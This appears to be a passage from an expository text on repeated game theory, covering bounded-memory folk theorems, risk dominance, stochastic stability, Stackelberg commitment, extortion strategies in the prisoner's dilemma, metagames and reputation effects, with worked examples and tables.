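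Neither player can fake the signal alone, because it requires both to cooperate and the other player defects during the punishment. The DD round marks the end of the signal. If the cycle went straight from CC to DC, X could cooperate once more and prolong the signal without Y noticing. With DD in between, X can prolong the signal only if Y also cooperates.

Unequal payoffs are also possible. With twenty rounds of CC, one of DD and twenty of DC, X averages about 3.93 and Y about 1.49. This is close to the very unfair division of 4 and 1.5 that players with unlimited memory can sustain. Here, too, Y accepts these payoffs if he is patient enough.

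The amount of memory players need also depends on how many actions they have. In *Repeated games with one-memory* (2009), the same three economists show that one round can be enough when the set of actions is rich, such as a continuous range of prices, because players can then record the whole history in tiny variations of their current actions. In two-player games, the result also requires that the same punishment work against both players. Players with only two actions cannot encode the history this way, and in some games with finitely many actions, one round of memory cannot support any efficient outcome as a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

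The 2016 version, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, extends the result to players who can randomise, which lowers the minimax payoff in some games. In the battle of the sexes, a player can hold their partner's payoff down to 3 by always going to the same place, but to 7/3 by choosing between the places at random. This lower minimax payoff makes more payoff pairs possible.

These theorems assume that each player sees exactly what the other did. Barlo and colleagues contrast them with a result by Cole and Kocherlakota for a prisoner's dilemma in which the players see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions. For some parameters, permanent defection is the only equilibrium in which players with finite memory react to the signals in the same way, however patient they are, while unlimited memory allows other equilibria of this kind.

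## Theories of which equilibrium is reached when neither player leads

Limited memory rules out few of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows, so something else must explain which one the players reach. Economists have looked for an explanation in the payoffs. The simplest case is a single round of the stag hunt, where two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3.

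### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of comparing equilibria. Under one of them, an equilibrium payoff-dominates another if both players earn more in it, so hunting stag together payoff-dominates hunting hare together.

Risk dominance accounts for each player's doubt about what the other will do. If Y hunts stag with probability q, X gets 4q on average from hunting stag and 3q + 2(1 − q) from hunting hare, so stag is worth choosing only if q is at least 2/3. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its action is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Against such a partner, X gets an average of 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare is risk dominant.

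*Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) describes the reasoning behind Harsanyi and Selten's more general definition. X does not know how confident Y is that she will hunt stag, so she treats every degree of confidence from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Y hunts stag only if his confidence is at least 2/3. X therefore puts the chance that he hunts stag at 1/3, half the 2/3 she needs to hunt stag herself.

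When the players' positions differ, the test multiplies what X would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium by what Y would lose by deviating alone from it. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant.

| Equilibrium | X's loss | Y's loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, both hunt stag | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt, both hunt hare | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Battle of the sexes, X's favourite | 4 | 2 | 8 |
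| Battle of the sexes, Y's favourite | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Snowdrift, X shovels alone | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Snowdrift, Y shovels alone | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

Neither criterion can select between the two pure-strategy equilibria of the battle of the sexes or the snowdrift game, because swapping the players turns one equilibrium into the other. A theory that treats the players alike and must select a single equilibrium can select only the mixed-strategy one, even though both players in the battle of the sexes prefer either pure-strategy equilibrium to it.

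Payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict in the stag hunt, and the conflict can be much sharper than it is here. In a textbook example that Blonski and Spagnolo discuss, two cooperators get 9 each and two defectors get 7 each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 8 and the cooperator gets 0. The products are 1 for cooperation and 49 for defection, and cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 7/8 likely to cooperate. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in such cases, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and put risk dominance first.

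### Counting mistakes

Two models published five years after Harsanyi and Selten's book lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium without assuming that anyone reasons about risk. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob developed one, and Young (1993) presented the other in *The Evolution of Conventions*. In both, members of a population play the game repeatedly, respond as well as they can to what others did before, and occasionally make mistakes.

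Suppose there are ten hunters. In each period every hunter intends to make the best reply to the previous period's choices, but with a small probability ε does the opposite. Stag is the best reply if at least seven of the ten hunted stag last time. So four mistakes in the same period are enough to turn a population of stag hunters to hare, while it takes seven to turn a population of hare hunters to stag.

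For small ε, the chance of four mistakes in one period is about 210ε⁴, and the chance of seven is about 120ε⁷. The population therefore spends roughly (4/7)ε³ of its time hunting stag, and this share approaches zero as mistakes become rarer. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share does not approach zero, and here only hunting hare qualifies.

The same count works in other symmetric two-by-two games with two such equilibria. An action is not risk dominant if it is worth choosing only when more than half of the others choose it. Abandoning such an action takes fewer mistakes than establishing it, so in a population large enough for rounding not to matter, rare mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium. Young's model assumes that players know less than the ten well-informed hunters do, because they see only an incomplete sample of past play.

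### How long selection takes

The prediction concerns the very long run. For the ten hunters, the average waiting times are:

| Chance of a mistake | Wait to leave stag | Wait to leave hare | Share of periods spent on stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78 periods | 110,000 periods | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 500,000 periods | 860 billion periods | 1 in 1.7 million |

Larger populations take even longer to switch. With a hundred hunters, 34 must err at the same time before the population leaves stag. Even if each hunter errs one time in ten, the average wait is about 14 billion periods, so over any realistic span of time a population of that size keeps hunting whatever it hunted at the start.

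According to *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…* (2000), a population can switch conventions much faster if it can pause at stable points along the way instead of changing all at once. For example, suppose the hundred hunters are divided into ten separate groups of ten, and hunters respond only to choices made within their own group. Four mistakes are then enough to convert one group, which stays converted while the others change. With a mistake rate of one in ten, it takes about 230 periods on average for all ten groups to abandon stag.

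A more basic objection is that counting mistakes gives a definite answer only under an assumption about their relative frequency. Suppose hunters are more careful while everyone hunts stag, and err with probability ε² instead of ε. Leaving stag still takes four mistakes, but their joint probability is now of order ε⁸, while the probability of leaving hare remains of order ε⁷. As ε shrinks, the population spends almost all its time hunting stag. If mistakes that lose more are rarer, hare becomes more secure instead, since a mistake reduces a hunter's payoff by about 1 when everyone hunts stag and by about 2 when everyone hunts hare.

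The way players adjust also matters. In a model by Ille, players on a grid meet only their neighbours and copy whichever neighbour did best in the last period. When they observe and interact with the same small set of neighbours, they tend to reach the efficient convention even if it is risk dominated. Imitation can help because, with the payoffs used here, a stag hunter surrounded by other stag hunters averages 4, while a hare hunter can never average more than 3. Ille finds that the risk-dominant convention becomes more likely as players interact with a larger set of others.

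### The stag hunt inside the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has too many equilibria to compare one by one. Harsanyi and Selten's general method does not help, because they defined it only for finite games. It adjusts beliefs along a continuous path until they reach an equilibrium. Blonski and Spagnolo explain that such a path need not exist when equilibria lie arbitrarily close together, as they do in the infinitely repeated game. Many strategies also behave identically when they meet. For example, grim trigger and tit-for-tat cooperate forever, so neither can be risk dominant over the other.

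Spagnolo and Blonski (2001), in an early version of *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, compared cooperation directly with permanent defection. They found that cooperation is often an equilibrium but risk dominated, including in a standard model of two firms that collude to restrict output.

The comparison needs only two strategies, grim trigger and always-defect. With the standard payoffs, X's average payoffs per round are:

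| X's strategy | Y plays grim trigger | Y plays always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 3 | δ |
| Always-defect | 5 − 4δ | 1 |

At δ = 0.75, the four entries are 3, 0.75, 2 and 1. This is a stag hunt, in which grim trigger corresponds to hunting the stag and always-defect to hunting the hare.

Let q be the probability that Y plays grim trigger. X does at least as well with grim trigger if

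3q + δ(1 − q) ≥ (5 − 4δ)q + (1 − q).

When δ is above 1/2, this rearranges to

q ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Average number of rounds | Belief needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.06 |

Cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 1/2, but at that point X has to be certain that Y will cooperate. It becomes risk dominant only at δ = 3/5, so between the two values a player with no idea whether the other will cooperate would do better to defect.

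Cooperation is least risky with grim trigger in this comparison. Against always-defect, grim trigger loses only one unit, in the first round, and no strategy that opens with cooperation can lose less. Tit-for-tat does equally well, but forgiveness makes cooperation riskier. At δ = 0.9, generous tit-for-tat with x = 1/4 sometimes cooperates again after a defection, and X should choose it over always-defect only if she thinks there is at least a 0.32 probability that Y will play it too. Blonski and Spagnolo accordingly predict that players can be more forgiving when cooperation carries less risk.

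The same reduction can change which equilibrium is risk dominant in the stag hunt itself. Suppose each hunter either always hunts hare, or hunts stag until someone hunts hare and then hunts hare forever. To start with stag, a hunter must believe that the other will do so with probability at least 2(1 − δ)/(3 − δ). This threshold is 2/3 in a single round and falls to 1/2 at δ = 1/3, so stag hunting is risk dominant when the hunters expect to meet more than one and a half times.

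### Why the sucker's payoff matters

The two thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma differ by one term. Grim trigger supports cooperation as an equilibrium when

δ(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R),

so that the future gain from cooperating outweighs the immediate temptation to defect. For cooperation to be risk dominant, the gain must also cover the loss from cooperating with a defector:

δ(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)[(T − R) + (P − S)].

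Only the second condition contains S. If S falls from 0 to −4 while the other standard payoffs stay the same, grim trigger still supports cooperation when δ is at least 1/2, but the risk-dominance threshold rises from 3/5 to 7/9. Under Harsanyi and Selten's original rule, which gives priority to payoff dominance, this change in S would have no effect, because mutual cooperation payoff-dominates mutual defection whenever it is an equilibrium.

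Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the same threshold from axioms. According to Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, the axioms require that rescaling the payoffs change nothing, that a higher δ never hurt cooperation, and that cooperation disappear as S becomes extremely low. The remaining axioms make the criterion a sum of separate terms for R − P, T − R and P − S, and give the last two equal weight. Giving the fear of being exploited (P − S) twice the weight of the temptation to exploit (T − R) would raise the threshold from 3/5 to 2/3 at the standard payoffs.

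Breitmoser objects that these axioms concern the stage-game payoffs and do not identify the strategies players would use. He connects the threshold to a class of strategies he calls semi-grim. A semi-grim player tends to cooperate after CC and defect after DD. After CD or DC, the player cooperates with an intermediate probability that does not depend on who defected.

The link to 3/5 follows from the condition for two equalizers in the previous section. If p₂ = p₃, that condition requires

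p₁ − p₄ = 3/(5δ) and p₁ − p₂ = 2/(5δ).

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so δ must be at least 3/5. At exactly 3/5, the strategy is (1, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Each player is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every outcome, so a player who forgets the last outcome does no worse.

Breitmoser proves that above the threshold, and only there, some equilibrium of this kind is also the limit of equilibria in which players choose the less profitable action with a small probability that depends on how much payoff they lose by choosing it. This gives the threshold a strategic meaning, but the result again depends on the choice of noise. Breitmoser acknowledges an earlier proof that, in general, no equilibrium built on such indifference survives small random changes in the payoffs.

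### The basin of attraction

Risk dominance divides games into two classes, although the belief that X needs varies continuously with δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use this belief itself as a measure of how fragile cooperation is. They call it the size of the basin of attraction of always-defect. In terms of the stage-game payoffs, as Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, write it, the size is

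(P − S) / [R + P − T − S + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)].

The term "basin of attraction" comes from models of populations that gradually adopt whichever strategy earns more. At δ = 0.75, the basin of always-defect has size 0.2. If more than a fifth of the population starts with grim trigger, grim trigger earns more and spreads, and if fewer do, always-defect takes over. The measure is therefore the share of possible starting points that lead to defection. Cooperation is risk dominant when this share is below 1/2. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) sets the measure to 1 when cooperation is not an equilibrium.

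Ranking games by how far δ lies above the minimum for cooperation can give a different order from ranking them by the size of the basin of always-defect. Suppose T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. With R = 48 and δ = 1/2, δ is 0.42 above the minimum, and with R = 40 and δ = 3/4 it is 0.35 above. The basin of always-defect is nevertheless larger in the first game, at 0.38 against 0.27, because only two rounds are expected and a player who cooperates with a defector has less time to make up for the loss.

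If grim trigger and always-defect were the only strategies, the counting argument would also select cooperation whenever δ exceeds 3/5. Allowing more strategies can reverse this result. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a 2002 proof by Oscar Volij that always-defect is the only stochastically stable strategy when the players are finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states. The two-strategy comparison also omits always-cooperate, which can lead cooperation to collapse. Among grim-trigger players, always-cooperate earns 3 just as they do, so nothing stops it from spreading, and once it is common enough, always-defect can invade.

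### Choosing at once, with nothing to bind the players

All these theories assume that X and Y choose without seeing each other's choice and that neither can make a binding promise. Talking beforehand may not remove the risk. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990, using the game with payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0, that a player who intends to defect still wants the other to cooperate. In the stag hunt used here, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 otherwise. Both a sincere stag hunter and a hare hunter would therefore promise to hunt stag, so the listener learns nothing from the promise.

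The risk also depends on the players moving simultaneously. Ghidoni and Suetens consider a prisoner's dilemma in which X leads and Y follows within each round. Y can cooperate only when X does, so he never receives S, whatever he believes about her. If X knows his payoffs, she can anticipate this and cooperate as soon as δ reaches 1/2. The basin of always-defect then falls to zero at δ = 1/2, whereas with simultaneous moves it would still be 1.

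In the stag hunt, a hunter who could visibly commit to hunting stag would not need to form a belief about her partner, because his best reply would be to join her. In the battle of the sexes, payoff dominance and risk dominance cannot select between the two meeting places, but the partner who could commit first would get her favourite.

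## Theory of committing to a strategy before the other player

When the players choose at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do. If X commits to a strategy first, Y sees it before choosing a reply and doesn't have to guess. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who noticed that a firm can gain by setting its output before a rival does.

### One round

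In a single round, X looks at Y's best reply to each of her actions and commits to the action that leaves her better off.

| Game | X commits to | Y's best reply | Payoffs (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defect | defect | 1, 1 |
| Snowdrift | defect | cooperate (shovel) | 5, 2.5 |
| Stag hunt | stag | stag | 4, 4 |
| Battle of the sexes | her favourite place | the same place | 5, 3 |
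| Matching pennies | heads or tails | the other side | −1, 1 |

Committing first does not change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, because Y defects whatever X does. In the stag hunt, it removes the doubt about the other player's choice that made hare the safer option. In the snowdrift game and the battle of the sexes, it lets X choose whichever of the two equilibria she prefers. In matching pennies, X loses if she commits first, because Y can respond to her action.

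In the first four games, X would not want to change her action after seeing Y's reply. Commitment can also take the players to an outcome where she would, as in this example from Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*:

| | Y plays left | Y plays right |
|---|---|---|
| X plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| X plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns X one unit more than down, whatever Y does. If the players choose simultaneously, X therefore plays up, Y plays left, and both get 1. If X commits to down, Y plays right and X gets 2. Telling Y that she will play down does not work, because Y knows that X could still switch to up and earn 3.

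### Committing to a mixture

X may also be able to commit to probabilities, so that Y knows how likely each action is but not which one X will play. In Conitzer's game, Y plays right if the probability of down is above 1/2. X gets almost 2.5 by setting it just above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, Y is indifferent, and theorists usually assume that Y then does what X prefers.

In matching pennies, X can commit to choosing by a fair coin toss, which gives her an average payoff of zero. But if she shows Y the result of the toss before he moves, he will win every time.

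Mixing does not help X in the other four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Y defects against any mixture, and in the other three, X already gets her highest possible payoff.

Conitzer explains why the best mixed commitment is never worse for the leader, X, than a Nash equilibrium. X can always commit to her equilibrium strategy. Every action that Y uses in the equilibrium is then still a best reply, so if he breaks ties in her favour, she does at least as well as in the equilibrium. Y, however, can do worse as the follower than in an equilibrium. In the snowdrift game he gets 2.5 as the follower, but would get about 2.71 in the equilibrium where both drivers randomise.

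### Who would choose to lead

The players may be able to choose when to act. Suppose that each first picks an early or a late turn, and both learn the other's pick before they act. If they pick different turns, the late player sees the early player's action. If they pick the same turn, they act simultaneously. X's payoffs are then:

| Game | X leads | X follows | Both act at once | Turns they pick |
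|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | any |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 2.5 | 2.71 | both early |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 4 | 2 | one early, one late |
| Battle of the sexes | 5 | 3 | 2.33 | one early, one late |
| Matching pennies | −1 | 1 | 0 | both late |

The column for acting at once assumes the least helpful equilibrium, in which the hunters hunt hare, and the drivers and the couple randomise.

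In the battle of the sexes, each partner wants to lead but would rather follow than act at the same time. In equilibrium one of them leads, but it can be either one, so the disagreement about where to meet becomes a disagreement about who goes first. In the snowdrift game, a follower does worse than a driver who acts at the same time, so both drivers move early and neither leads.

### The most that a leader can get

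In a repeated game, X can commit to rewarding or punishing Y for what he does. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, calculate an upper limit on how much X can earn per round this way. Y will not accept less than his minimax payoff, so X can earn at most what she gets from the mixture of the four outcomes that is best for her while giving him at least that much.

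In the standard prisoner's dilemma, Y can secure 1 by always defecting. The best mixture for X uses only CC and DC, the two ends of the edge of the feasible figure along which she can gain only if Y loses. If CC makes up a share w of the rounds and DC the rest, then

s_X = 5 − 2w and s_Y = 3w.

Y needs 3w to be at least 1, so the lowest possible w is 1/3, which gives X 13/3, or about 4.33. This is also the limit of an extortioner's payoff as χ grows, and in both cases X has to leave Y slightly more than 1.

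Repetition does not raise the leader's maximum in the other four games. In matching pennies, neither player can average more than zero against a good reply, and in the remaining three, X already gets her highest payoff in a single round.

### Five rounds of memory or one

X can get close to 13/3 with a five-round cycle. She cooperates twice and then defects three times, repeating this as long as Y cooperates in every round. If Y ever defects, she defects forever. Y earns 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, which averages 1.2, and X earns 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, which averages 4.2. After a defection Y would average at most 1, so he keeps cooperating.

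Memory-one extortion with χ = 16 gives the same result:

s_X = (2 + 13 × 16)/(2 + 3 × 16) = 4.2 and s_Y = (12 + 3 × 16)/(2 + 3 × 16) = 1.2.

With φ at its maximum of 1/65, the strategy is (7/13, 0, 4/13, 0). If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two fifths of the rounds, as in the cycle, but at random.

The cycle needs more memory because X has to know where she is in it and whether Y has defected. Suppose she remembers n rounds and punishes a defection only until she forgets it. Y's best moment to defect is her second cooperative round, just before she was going to defect anyway. He earns 3, then 5, then 0 for n rounds until she forgets, which averages 8/(n + 2) per round. With n = 4 this is 1.33, more than the 1.2 he gets by complying. With n = 5 it is 1.14, so five rounds of memory are enough to deter him.

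The extortioner can randomise her moves instead of remembering four rounds. Each time Y defects, she lowers her probability of cooperating in the next round by enough that, on average, he loses more than he gains from defecting.

The cycle requires a higher discount factor δ than extortion with χ = 16. Even if X punishes forever, Y goes along with the cycle only if δ is at least about 0.95, because in the second cooperative round he faces three rounds with a payoff of 0. Extortion with χ = 16 is possible from δ = 7/13, or about 0.54. At this threshold, X opens with D and then plays (1, 0, 4/7, 0). Against a Y who always cooperates, X defects for a random number of rounds and then cooperates forever.

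It does better because it puts Y's bad rounds first, so he always has good rounds to look forward to. X can also do this without randomising. At δ = 0.8, she can defect for four rounds and cooperate from then on, again with permanent defection as the penalty. She gets about 4.18 and Y about 1.23.

### A known last round

Without commitment, rational players in a prisoner's dilemma of known length defect throughout. Collina and colleagues show that a leader, who commits to a strategy first, can avoid this. Their examples work for any number of rounds, and the table applies the same idea to ten rounds. In the last three rows of the table, X defects for the rest of the game if Y ever defects.

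| X's commitment | X's total | Y's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Cooperate for all ten rounds | 27 | 32 |
| Defect for five rounds, then cooperate | 37 | 17 |
| Defect for seven rounds, then cooperate | 41 | 11 |

Y's best reply to each of these three commitments is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when X can no longer punish him. If X defected for the first eight rounds, this reply would earn Y only 8 in total, so he would defect from the start and get 10. Seven is therefore the most rounds X can defect at the start while still getting Y to cooperate, and it earns her an average of 4.1 per round.

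X cooperates in the last round even though defecting would earn her one unit more. Without commitment she would defect, and Y would have no reason to tolerate the earlier rounds.

Collina and colleagues extend the method to every two-player game. The leader prescribes a sequence of outcomes that starts with the follower's worst and ends with his best, and she threatens to hold him to his minimax payoff if he departs from it. Her average payoff falls short of the upper limit by an amount proportional to 1/T. In the prisoner's dilemma the follower gets at least the payoff of 1 he would have had without a leader, but in some games a leader can make him much worse off than he would be in a single round.

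### Ultimatums

Press and Dyson compare extortion to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In extortion, X's proposal is the extortion factor. Y accepts it by cooperating and rejects it by defecting, in which case both get 1.

| χ | Y's loss per round if he refuses | X's loss per round if he refuses |
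|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 3.20 |

If Y refuses, X always loses χ times as much as Y. As X demands a larger χ, Y loses less by refusing and X loses more.

Refusing can benefit Y only if X might lower χ in response. Press and Dyson write that if she has fixed her strategy for good, his resistance is futile. If Y can reason about her, they advise her to keep watching for signs of refusal, and perhaps to reduce χ to its fair value of 1. But if X is willing to lower χ, she has not really committed, and if Y suspects this, he has a reason to keep refusing.

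Y may also be able to commit before X. If he commits to tit-for-tat, her best reply is to cooperate, and both get 3. If he commits to extortion with χ = 3, the most she can get is 1.91.

The players may also commit without seeing each other's choice. If each can either extort with χ = 3 or always cooperate, their payoffs are:

| | Y extorts | Y always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| X extorts | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 |
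| X always cooperates | 1.91, 3.73 | 3, 3 |

This is a snowdrift game. Each player wants to be the one who extorts but would rather give in than have both extort, which ends in mutual defection.

In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion published by Edge, William Press suggests a treaty for players who both understand zero-determinant strategies. Each uses an equalizer, such as (1, 1/2, 3/4, 1/2), to fix the other's payoff at 3. If one player's payoff drops, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time before restoring it.

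Because both players use equalizers, neither can raise or lower their own payoff by choosing differently. A player therefore loses nothing by punishing a violation, but the treaty works only if each player expects the other to punish violations.

### Strategies that respond to strategies

In the 1960s Nigel Howard proposed a theory of what he called metagames, in which players choose rules for responding to each other's strategies, and he published a book about it in 1971. The theory applies even to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

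At the first level, X chooses C or D, and Y chooses a policy for responding to each. He has four policies: always cooperate, always defect, copy X, or do the opposite. If he copies her, X does best by cooperating. But if she is going to cooperate, he would rather always defect and get 5. Mutual defection is therefore still the only equilibrium outcome.

At the second level, X also chooses a rule, which gives her action for each of Y's policies. There are 16 such rules. One of them picks her best action every time:

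| Y's policy | X's action | Payoffs (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | D | 5, 0 |
| Always defect | D | 1, 1 |
| Copy X | C | 3, 3 |
| Do the opposite | D | 5, 0 |

Against this rule, Y does best by copying. X has no better reply to copying than cooperating, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium if X uses the same rule except that X cooperates with a Y who always cooperates. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, with X defecting against every policy, but X never does better with that rule than with the one in the table and does worse if Y copies.

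The second level is easier to understand as a sequence of moves. Y commits to a policy, X sees it and chooses an action, and the policy then determines Y's action. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium because Y can commit to copying X and she can see that he has. If he could drop the policy after she cooperates, he would defect and get 5 instead of 3, and the original dilemma would return. Nigel Howard (1976) calls his solution descriptive rather than normative in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames*.

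Computer programs can make such policies visible. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, J. V. Howard (1988) imagines a tournament of one-round games in which every program reads its opponent's code before it moves. His MIRROR program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With his payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, if five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another once, each MIRROR earns 13 and each defector 9.

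J. V. Howard prints a working program that recognises copies of itself. It contains a quoted copy of its own instructions and compares the opponent's code with that copy. But a few extra spaces are enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Howard suggests comparing only the part of the code that plays the prisoner's dilemma, so that programs that differ elsewhere can still cooperate.

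He also considers a program that runs on a faster computer, predicts its opponent's move and copies it. This corresponds to copying at the first level of a metagame, and a slower program that has this information should cooperate. But no program of this kind is best, since a faster one could always predict it.

### Reputation in place of commitment

A player who cannot bind herself may still benefit from a reputation for always doing the same thing. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved this in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* for a patient player facing opponents who do not plan ahead. In the simplest version, X meets a new Y in every round. Each Y knows what X did before and thinks there is some chance, however small, that she is a committed type who always plays the action she would most like to commit to. If X is patient enough, every Nash equilibrium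 gives her nearly as much as she would get as the leader.

The short proof in Wolitzky's *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024) applies easily to the snowdrift game. Suppose every new driver starts with a 1% belief that X is the committed type, who never shovels. The driver shovels if he thinks the probability that X will defect is above 4/7. If he thinks it is lower and she defects, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is the committed type by a factor of at least 7/4. Starting from 0.01, this can happen at most eight times, because a ninth would take the probability above 1.

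So an X who always defects will meet at most eight drivers who refuse to shovel. She gets 1 from each of them and 5 from everyone else. At δ = 0.99, her average discounted payoff is at least 4.69, even if all eight come first. X can always choose this strategy, so no equilibrium can give her less.

This is a strong form of equilibrium selection. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) explains that without the committed type, a patient player facing short-lived opponents can earn anything from her minimax payoff to some upper limit. The committed type rules out everything below the leader's payoff, which in several standard examples is also the upper limit. Wolitzky contrasts this result, in which greater patience makes the prediction more precise, with the folk theorem, in which it allows more outcomes.

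The result does not help X in the prisoner's dilemma. A Y who plays only once defects even if he is sure that she will cooperate, so she does best with a reputation for defecting, which earns her 1. To get more, she needs a Y who cares about future rounds.

### How much opponents need to remember

Fudenberg and Levine assume that every opponent knows the whole history. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, considers buyers who know only how often a seller made high or low effort in the last K rounds, not the order. Each buyer decides whether to trust the seller. Pei assumes that high effort lowers the seller's payoff less when the buyer trusts her. A patient seller then gets at least her leader's payoff in every equilibrium, even if K is 1.

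Pei proves that it is never optimal for the seller to cheat and then rebuild her reputation, even if a short memory would let her rebuild it quickly. She would have to make an effort while buyers distrust her, when effort lowers her payoff more, and slack off while they trust her, when it lowers her payoff less. If the effort is worthwhile when buyers distrust her, it is also worthwhile when they trust her.

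Longer memories can hurt the buyers. Suppose buyers remember the last K rounds and expect the seller to slack off once every K rounds. A buyer who sees one lapse knows that she is not the committed type, but he puts the chance of another lapse in his own round at only about 1/K. If K is large, he trusts her anyway, so the seller goes unpunished and has reason to keep lapsing. Pei finds that buyers get nearly their best payoff in every equilibrium only if K is below a certain limit.

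These results require the game to last long enough. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that players' actions may end some games early, for instance when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank. If that is likely to happen before opponents have learned what to expect, the early rounds are no longer a small part of the total, and the guarantee fails.

### Two patient players

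Reputation is a much weaker substitute for commitment when Y is as patient as X. X has to play her preferred action long enough to convince Y that she will keep playing it, and a patient Y needs more convincing before he gives in. What she loses while convincing him therefore grows along with what she gains afterward.

Wolitzky describes another problem, which remains even if X is far more patient than Y. By going to her favourite place every evening, X can convince Y that she will keep doing so as long as he stays away. But she cannot show him what she would do if he joined her. He may suspect that she would start to punish him, and since he never joins her, she cannot prove him wrong.

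This suspicion cannot deter Y if X's action already holds him to his minimax payoff, because she has no worse punishment to threaten. Wolitzky attributes a result of this kind to Klaus Schmidt. In the snowdrift game, X holds Y to his minimax payoff of 2.5 by never shovelling, so if she is much more patient than he is, she can count on a payoff of nearly 5. The result does not apply in the battle of the sexes, because Y gets 3 by joining her, which is more than his minimax payoff of 7/3.

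If both partners in the battle of the sexes try to build a reputation, they cannot both succeed. Wolitzky guesses that they would fight a war of attrition until one of them gives in.

Reputation can fail even when the players want the same thing. Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas studied a game in which both players get 1 if both choose B, and otherwise both get nothing. Each player has some probability of being committed to B. If that probability is small and both players are very patient, some equilibria still give both almost nothing. According to Wolitzky, reputation works again in this game if both players' strategies depend on only a limited number of past rounds, or if each player always has some chance of misreading the other's action.

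Reputation can also sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. If each player has a small chance of being committed to tit-for-tat, both cooperate until the last few rounds. But this prediction depends on which committed type the theorist chooses. Wolitzky cites Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem that, with a suitable type for each player, a long enough game can produce almost any pair of payoffs above those of a one-round equilibrium.

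### Commitments that the other player sees imperfectly

A follower often has to infer a mixed commitment from the leader's past play. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) show in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* that, outside zero-sum games, the leader's best mixture usually fails if the follower is at all uncertain about it. That mixture leaves the follower almost indifferent between his options, so a small error in his estimate changes his reply.

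In Conitzer's game, for example, suppose X plays down with probability d. Y watches some rounds, then replies as if the frequencies he saw were X's true probabilities.

| Rounds Y has watched | d | Chance that Y plays right | X's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 2.16 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 2.36 |

The mixture that would earn X 2.5 if Y knew it exactly earns her only 1.5, less than she gets by always playing down. She does better with a safety margin, which can shrink as Y sees more. Muthukumar and Sahai give a general method for choosing the margin and prove that the leader's payoff then approaches what she would get with a perfectly visible commitment. They also find that she has little to gain by misleading the follower. The problem does not arise in matching pennies, because a fair coin toss averages zero whatever Y believes.

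Muthukumar and Sahai assume that Y knows X has committed to something. If he does not know this, even a fixed action can lose its effect. Suppose X chooses up or down first and Y sees her choice correctly 99% of the time. If he is certain that she plays down, he treats any observation of up as an error and plays right whatever he sees. She would then switch to up and get 3, so he cannot be certain of down in equilibrium.

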